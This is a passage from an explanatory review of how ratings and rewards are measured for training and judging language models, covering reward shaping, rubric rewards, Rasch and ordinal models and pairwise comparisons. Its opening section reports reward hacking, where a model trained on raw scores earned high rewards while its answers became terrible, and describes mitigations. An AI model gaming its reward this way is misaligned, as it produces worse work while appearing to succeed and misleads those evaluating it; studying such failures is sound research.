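Later work suggests that some of the benefit of recoding has little to do with spacing. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the probability that an answer is good as the reward, instead of the logarithm of that probability, so every reward was between 0 and 1. They trained a small Gemma model on UltraFeedback pairs with PPO, an older method in which a second model learns to predict the rewards. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, corrected for length, so 50% means no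 improvement.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of the probability | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from its lowest to its highest value so far | 67.0% |
| Probability | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the model learned to collect very high rewards while its answers became terrible, a failure known as *reward hacking*. The fourth method came close to the best, although at any given moment it rescales rewards linearly and so preserves their relative spacing. Standardising is also linear, but it doesn't limit the reward, and it failed. Keeping rewards within a small range therefore seems to have mattered more than the shape of the curve. Fu and colleagues report a smaller benefit under GRPO, which doesn't train a second model to predict rewards.

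### Rubric scores as rewards

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers turned to rubrics to train models on tasks with no single correct answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a list of criteria written for each prompt into a reward. A judge can check each criterion separately, and a formula then adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Or the judge can read the whole list and give one overall score, in which case the weighting depends on the judge rather than the developer.

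Yes-or-no criteria remove the question of whether a 7 is halfway between a 4 and a 10, but adding them up still gives each one a fixed weight. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with about seven such criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. With seven equally weighted criteria, meeting one more adds 0.14 to the score, whether it concerns a required word count or the main point of the request.

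How the criteria are combined can make a large difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models averaged 47.6 on the study's evaluation when trained on one overall score, but 29.5 when trained on separately judged criteria. The study's own method reached 45.8. Most of the gain over 29.5 was achieved by a simpler version that combined the criteria with a logical AND, which gives no credit for meeting the easy criteria while failing an important one.

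The same study had two judges score eleven models. Their rankings correlated at 0.84, but one gave the untrained model 33.7 and the other 54.1. That difference in level wouldn't affect GRPO if it were the same for every answer to a prompt, but ties would, because a group with identical rewards has no advantages to learn from. In one variant the study tried, 63% to 66% of the groups were tied.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. The model treats the criteria as exam questions that all measure one underlying quality, and estimates that quality from the pattern of passes and fails. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO with the usual rubric rewards across four benchmarks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest medical and science criteria. In a model of this type,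 a criterion counts for more when it sharply separates good answers from bad ones. Whether an answer warns about a dangerous drug interaction may have little to do with whether it meets the other criteria. That criterion would then count for little, even if leaving out the warning could do serious harm.

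## Methods that do not assume equal steps

Averaging treats every step on the scale as the same size, whereas *ordinal regression* estimates the step sizes from the ratings. It assumes that each answer has a latent quality on a continuous line, and that thresholds cut the line into bands, one for each rating. The bands can have different widths.

### Estimating the thresholds

In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain the method for researchers who study how people use computers. If latent quality follows a standard bell curve and 10% of the ratings are 1s, the threshold between 1 and 2 must be at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the next threshold is at −0.67, because 25% of the curve lies below it. The table continues their example with invented shares for the other ratings.

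| Rating | Share of ratings | Threshold above it | Width of the band | Share if quality rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.28 | Open-ended | 4% |
| 2 | 15% | −0.67 | 0.61 | 8% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.25 | 0.93 | 28% |
| 4 | 30% | 1.28 | 1.03 | 38% |
| 5 | 10% | None | Open-ended | 22% |

The last column is what the method predicts for a better model whose bell curve has the same width but lies half a unit higher. In general, a model with average quality $\mu$ gets a rating of $k$ or lower with probability

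$$P(\text{rating}\le k)=F(\tau_k-\mu)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the threshold above rating $k$ and $F(x)$ is the share of the assumed curve below $x$. Software finds the thresholds and the averages that together best fit every model's ratings. In this example, three successive improvements of half a unit would raise the mean rating by 0.51, 0.45 and 0.36 points, so the mean would understate the later ones.

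The method assumes a shape for the curve instead of equal steps. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) lists three common choices: the bell curve, the similar logistic curve and a lopsided extreme-value curve. The three curves give different band widths for the ratings above.

| Assumed curve | Width of band 2 | Width of band 3 | Width of band 4 | Band 4 relative to band 2 |
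|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.7 times |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.79 | 1.6 times |
| Extreme-value | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.9 times |

All three curves fit one model's ratings perfectly, but they differ on whether band 4 is wider than band 2. Ratings of several models can provide evidence for one curve over another, but only if the models differ by a simple shift in quality. The standard version also assumes that every model has the same thresholds and the same spread, which avoids Bond and Lang's objection without answering it. Syiem and Velloso explain how to let the spreads differ, but the objection then applies again.

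They also reanalysed an experiment in which 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, either by doing it or by watching one of three kinds of avatar. The original study reported no significant differences in how demanding people found the task. Ordinal regression found two, in physical demand and stress. This is weak evidence for the method, because nine questions with three comparisons each make 27 tests, and chance alone would usually make one or two of them significant at the 5% level.

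Ordinal regression probably gives similar results to a model that assumes equal steps when few ratings are at the ends of the scale. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect similar results for its ratings of caption quality. It still reports reruns of its main analyses as ordinal regressions, which is sensible because up to 37% of its ratings of how well people understood the captions were at the top of the scale.

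### Separating quality from severity

The *many-facet Rasch model*, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, also estimates how strict each rater is and how hard each question is. It compares neighbouring ratings. If $p_k$ is the probability of a rating of $k$, then

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta$ the difficulty of the question or criterion, $\alpha$ the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ the threshold for moving up to $k$. Suppose $\theta$ is 2, $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, and the threshold for a 4 is 0. The right-hand side is then 1, so the rater is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. A rater with a severity of 1.5 would be equally likely to give a 3 or a 4.

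As with standardising, the sets of items that raters score have to overlap, because otherwise the model can't separate a rater's severity from the quality of the items. The model also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything, and it has no term for how widely each rater spreads their scores. Benjamin and colleagues found that people differ greatly in this spread.

The *graded response model* does have such a term. The probability of a rating of at least $k$ is

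$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\beta_k)}}$$

where $\beta_k$ is the threshold and $a$, the *discrimination*, measures how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Bridge, the model that Maia Polo and colleagues use to compare judges with people, has the same form for human ratings, with $a$ fixed at 1.

### Nine language models and hate speech

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to ratings of social media comments by nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The comments came from a collection that 11,143 people had already rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Most questions had five options, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

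The language models' scores ranked 5,990 comments in much the same order as the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.916. For that comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol merged some of the options in the same way as the collection's creators had for the human ratings.

With all the original options, the thresholds were out of order on five questions. On insults and status only one step was out of order, but on dehumanisation, violence and genocide the thresholds had no consistent order. If the threshold for "agree" is higher than the one for "strongly agree", "agree" is never the most likely answer, because any comment hateful enough to make "agree" more likely than the option below it makes "strongly agree" even more likely. Averaging the answers as 1 to 5 would still count "agree" as a full step.

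The usual check of agreement would have missed this problem, because raters who all jump from one end of a scale to the other can still agree very well. On the violence question, the language models' agreement was 0.758 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.697 for people. People's thresholds were also out of order on the genocide question, so the collection's creators had merged that question's five options into two.

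The statistical model gives each judge one severity figure, which assumes that the judge is equally strict on every question. This assumption also failed in places. Sachdeva and Boudol tested it for the language models, and 30 of the 90 combinations of language model and question departed significantly from it. The language models applied the general label "hate speech" readily but interpreted the severe questions literally, a difference that one figure can't describe. For example, about 88% of both people and language models said that one comment about disabled people called for violence, but 75% of people and 11% of language models said it called for mass killing.

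Correcting for severity doesn't guarantee agreement about quality either. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to the ratings of the same summaries by 17 small language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when they kept only the three human experts and the seven largest language models, so much of the disagreement may have come from weaker raters.

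### Testing judges with slightly different prompts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model to test seven language-model judges. They gave each judge its usual prompt and three versions with trivial changes: typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They estimated separate discrimination and thresholds for each version, but a single quality value for each answer across all four. This let them separate the effect of the prompt from differences between answers.

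To pass a criterion, a judge had to meet two conditions. First, the spread of estimated quality among answers with the same rating could vary by no more than about 10% between versions of the prompt. Second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No judge passed every criterion. GPT-4o passed 6 of 20, and no judge passed any of the six criteria for images. The judges are no longer current and the pass marks are conventions, so the results are more useful for showing how the test works than for assessing judges in general.

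The study also shows that these models cannot estimate the thresholds for ratings a judge never gives, such as a 1 or a 2 on a five-point scale. Choi, Park and colleagues therefore compared judges by their estimates of quality instead of their thresholds.

### Whether the new scale has equal steps

Supporters of Rasch models often say the models turn ordinal ratings into interval measurements. Fisher says in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* that Rasch analysis reveals the "actual spacing" of the rating categories.

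The best argument for this comes from Perline, Wright and Wainer's *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), which connects the model to Luce and Tukey's theory that judgements of order can establish equal steps if two factors add together. Suppose a strict rater is as likely to pass answer Q as a lenient rater is to pass answer P. Q must then be better than P by the difference in the raters' severity. If the same is true of S and R, two answers higher up the scale, the step from R to S equals the step from P to Q. Stevens required some operation for finding equal intervals, and comparing raters in this way could be one.

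The ruler must stay the same length, so severity has to make the same difference everywhere. Part of this is testable. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the quality of three answers, and $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$ the leniency of three raters. If

$$a_1+l_2>a_2+l_1\quad\text{and}\quad a_2+l_3>a_3+l_2$$

then adding the two and cancelling what appears on both sides gives $a_1+l_3>a_3+l_1$. If the first two inequalities hold in the data and the third fails, no spacing can make the factors additive.

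Perline and colleagues ran this test on two datasets, with people in place of answers and test items in place of raters. In Rasch's own data on Danish army recruits taking an intelligence test, 11% of the testable cases failed in the more demanding direction. In American data on released prisoners, 24% of the cases did. For comparison, they cite a study of loudness in which between 0.2% and 2.6% failed. Yet the Rasch model's usual measure of overall fit looked fine for the prisoner data, and its estimates correlated at 0.997 with those of a program that searched for the recoding closest to additivity. A developer could therefore get results that look good from a Rasch model even when its central assumption is false.

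*Measurement and Mind* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that a Rasch model places its estimates on an interval scale, but the attribute behind them may have only an order. Replacing each quality $\theta$ with $e^\theta$, doing the same for the other terms, and dividing where the original equation subtracts gives an equation that predicts exactly the same ratings, so good fit can't show whether the attribute has equal steps. Answers at 0, 1 and 2 move to 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the steps between them are no longer equal. On the original scale, a language model whose answers are all at 1.1 has a higher average than one whose answers are split evenly between 0 and 2 (1.1 against 1), but on the new scale its average is lower (3.0 against 4.2).

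The Rasch model's distances also depend on the raters' inconsistency. If raters were perfectly consistent, answers above a threshold would always pass and answers below it would always fail, so the data would show only order. Critics call this the *Rasch paradox*, because removing error seems to make the measurement worse. Michell (2014) argues in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* that the paradox is real. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes the psychologist Norman Cliff, who had nearly the opposite worry, that test data contain too much error to show convincingly that the steps are equal.

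Developers can control a language-model judge's inconsistency directly by setting its temperature. If the judge gives its rating immediately as a single token, the left-hand side of the Rasch equation is the difference between two raw scores divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every distance on the Rasch scale, even though the judge and the answers are the same. This changes only the unit, so it does no harm when one judge rates everything at one temperature, but it matters when pooling judges whose outputs vary by different amounts.

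Defenders of the model disagree about whether good fit is enough to establish this kind of measurement. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that good fit doesn't automatically establish it, but maintains that the model could achieve it in principle. *Promoting the Rasch Model* treats measurement as equivalent to the data fitting the model, which settles the dispute only by definition. Many of the model's benefits don't depend on this dispute. A developer can use it to find a strict judge or an option that is never the most likely, whether or not a unit of $\theta$ is the same amount of quality everywhere.

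### From win rates to distances

Pairwise comparison avoids rating scales altogether. To turn the results into scores, developers commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer or model a score $\theta$ and assumes that A beats B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

The distance between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds of winning. A win rate of 50% gives a distance of 0, 73% gives 1, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6. The model also predicts that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A will beat C 88% of the time. A very different result would show that one score for each competitor isn't enough to explain the win rates.

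The spacing again depends on the chosen curve. With the logistic curve, going from a 90% win rate to 99% is a slightly bigger improvement than going from 50% to 90% (2.4 compared with 2.2). With a bell curve, it is a smaller improvement (1.05 compared with 1.28).

A distance also measures how reliably people prefer one answer rather than how much better it is, which was Whitfill and Slocum's objection to comparisons. Suppose the chance of winning depends on the true improvement divided by the noise in the comparison. The units of improvement in these invented examples are arbitrary.

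| Change to the answer | True improvement | Noise | Win rate | Bradley–Terry distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an obvious spelling mistake | 1 | 0.4 | 92% | 2.5 |
| Removing obviously dangerous advice | 10 | 4 | 92% | 2.5 |
| Correcting a wrong dose that many raters miss | 10 | 10 | 73% | 1.0 |

When two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, the noise can be very low because raters have no reason to prefer the worse one. More comparisons would make the win rates more precise but wouldn't separate the improvement from the noise.

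The same problem affects leaderboards. If model A always gets a 7, and model B gets a 5 on half the prompts and a 10 on the rest, each wins half of their comparisons and they get equal scores. This is true wherever 7 lies between 5 and 10, but only because the method ignores how much each model wins by.

Comparisons also can't show that both answers are bad, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* points out. The paper therefore combines a Bradley–Terry model with a many-facet Rasch model, so that ratings help establish how good the answers are. It adds terms for answer length, for the order in which the judge sees the answers, and for favouritism towards models from the judge's own developer. On MT-Bench, about 10% of model pairs change order between an uncorrected ranking and the corrected one.

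The estimate of favouritism is hard to trust, though. According to the study, GPT-4 judged the comparisons. If one judge makes every comparison, a model's quality and the judge's favouritism towards it appear in the formula only as a sum, so the comparisons can't separate them. Removing favouritism should also lower the scores of the favoured models, but the study reports that their scores rose.

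### Fewer points or more

Some developers replace ratings with a pass-or-fail question. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose middle ratings to avoid hard decisions, which a pass-or-fail question forces them to make. The collection of hateful comments gives this some support, since its creators had to reduce several five-option questions to two options before the answers fitted the Rasch model.

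hamel.dev also says that detecting differences takes larger samples with ratings than with pass-or-fail labels, but gives no data. If the ratings are reasonably accurate, the opposite is true. Suppose the quality of two models' answers follows bell curves with equal spreads and slightly different averages. A pass mark that half the answers reach would need about 57% more answers to detect the difference than exact quality scores would. A pass mark that 90% reach would need nearly three times as many. Pass-or-fail labels could still need fewer answers if raters choose between 3 and 4 almost at random.

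A pass mark also assumes a spacing between scores. It puts the whole scale into a single jump, which gives a $C$ of 1, the most uneven possible. Model B passes half the time whether the mark is 7 or 8, but model A always passes at 7 and never at 8. A pass mark is reasonable if it stands for something that matters, such as whether a customer could use the answer without edits, but not if someone chose it for convenience.

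Scales with more points, by contrast, have the advantage of breaking some ties, as Girrbach and colleagues found. Choi, Park and colleagues found that changing three conversation criteria from three points to five raised the share of variation that reflected differences between answers to at least 90% for every judge. Seven points brought no consistent further gain. Finer scales don't make the steps equal, and a judge may leave most of the extra numbers unused, as GPT-5 did on a scale from 0 to 100.

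### A check that needs no new model

A developer who already has ratings can check whether the spacing matters without fitting any of these models, using only the number of ratings at each point. Syiem and Velloso give these counts, for example, for the puzzle experiment they reanalysed. After the training, each person rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. The recoding that shrinks the top step turns the ratings into 1, 2, 3.3, 4.4 and 5, and the one that stretches it turns them into 1, 1.9, 2.8, 3.6 and 5. Both have a $C$ of about 0.14, within the range Kaiser and Lepinteur found for people's scales.

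| How people learned | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 | Average | Average, top step shrunk | Average, top step stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an avatar of themselves | 100% | 100% | 88% | 60% | 4.48 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Doing the task | 100% | 96% | 85% | 62% | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Watching a dissimilar avatar | 100% | 88% | 76% | 52% | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.03 |
| Watching a minimally similar avatar | 96% | 96% | 81% | 35% | 4.08 | 4.31 | 3.86 |

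At every point on the scale, each of the top two groups has at least as large a share of ratings at or above that point as each of the bottom two, so no order-preserving recoding can reverse those four comparisons. The order within the top pair and within the bottom pair remains to be checked.

The bottom two groups change places when the top step shrinks. Trying two recodings could easily miss a reversal, so it is better to calculate $C_{\min}$, the smallest amount of unevenness in the scale that would make two averages equal. It is 0.12 for the bottom pair, so the ordinary unevenness in how people use the scale could reverse their order. For the top pair it is 0.36, which is more unevenness than Kaiser and Lepinteur think likely.

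The lead in the top pair may still be due to chance. Each group had only 25 or 26 people, and ordinal regression found no significant difference between doing the task and any of the other three methods. A developer therefore needs to test whether a lead could be due to chance, as well as whether it depends on the spacing between ratings. The check also uses the ratings as given, so it can't detect differences in raters' severity or in quality among answers that all got the top rating. If several judges rated the same models, running the check separately on each judge's ratings shows whether the result depends on how one of them uses the scale.
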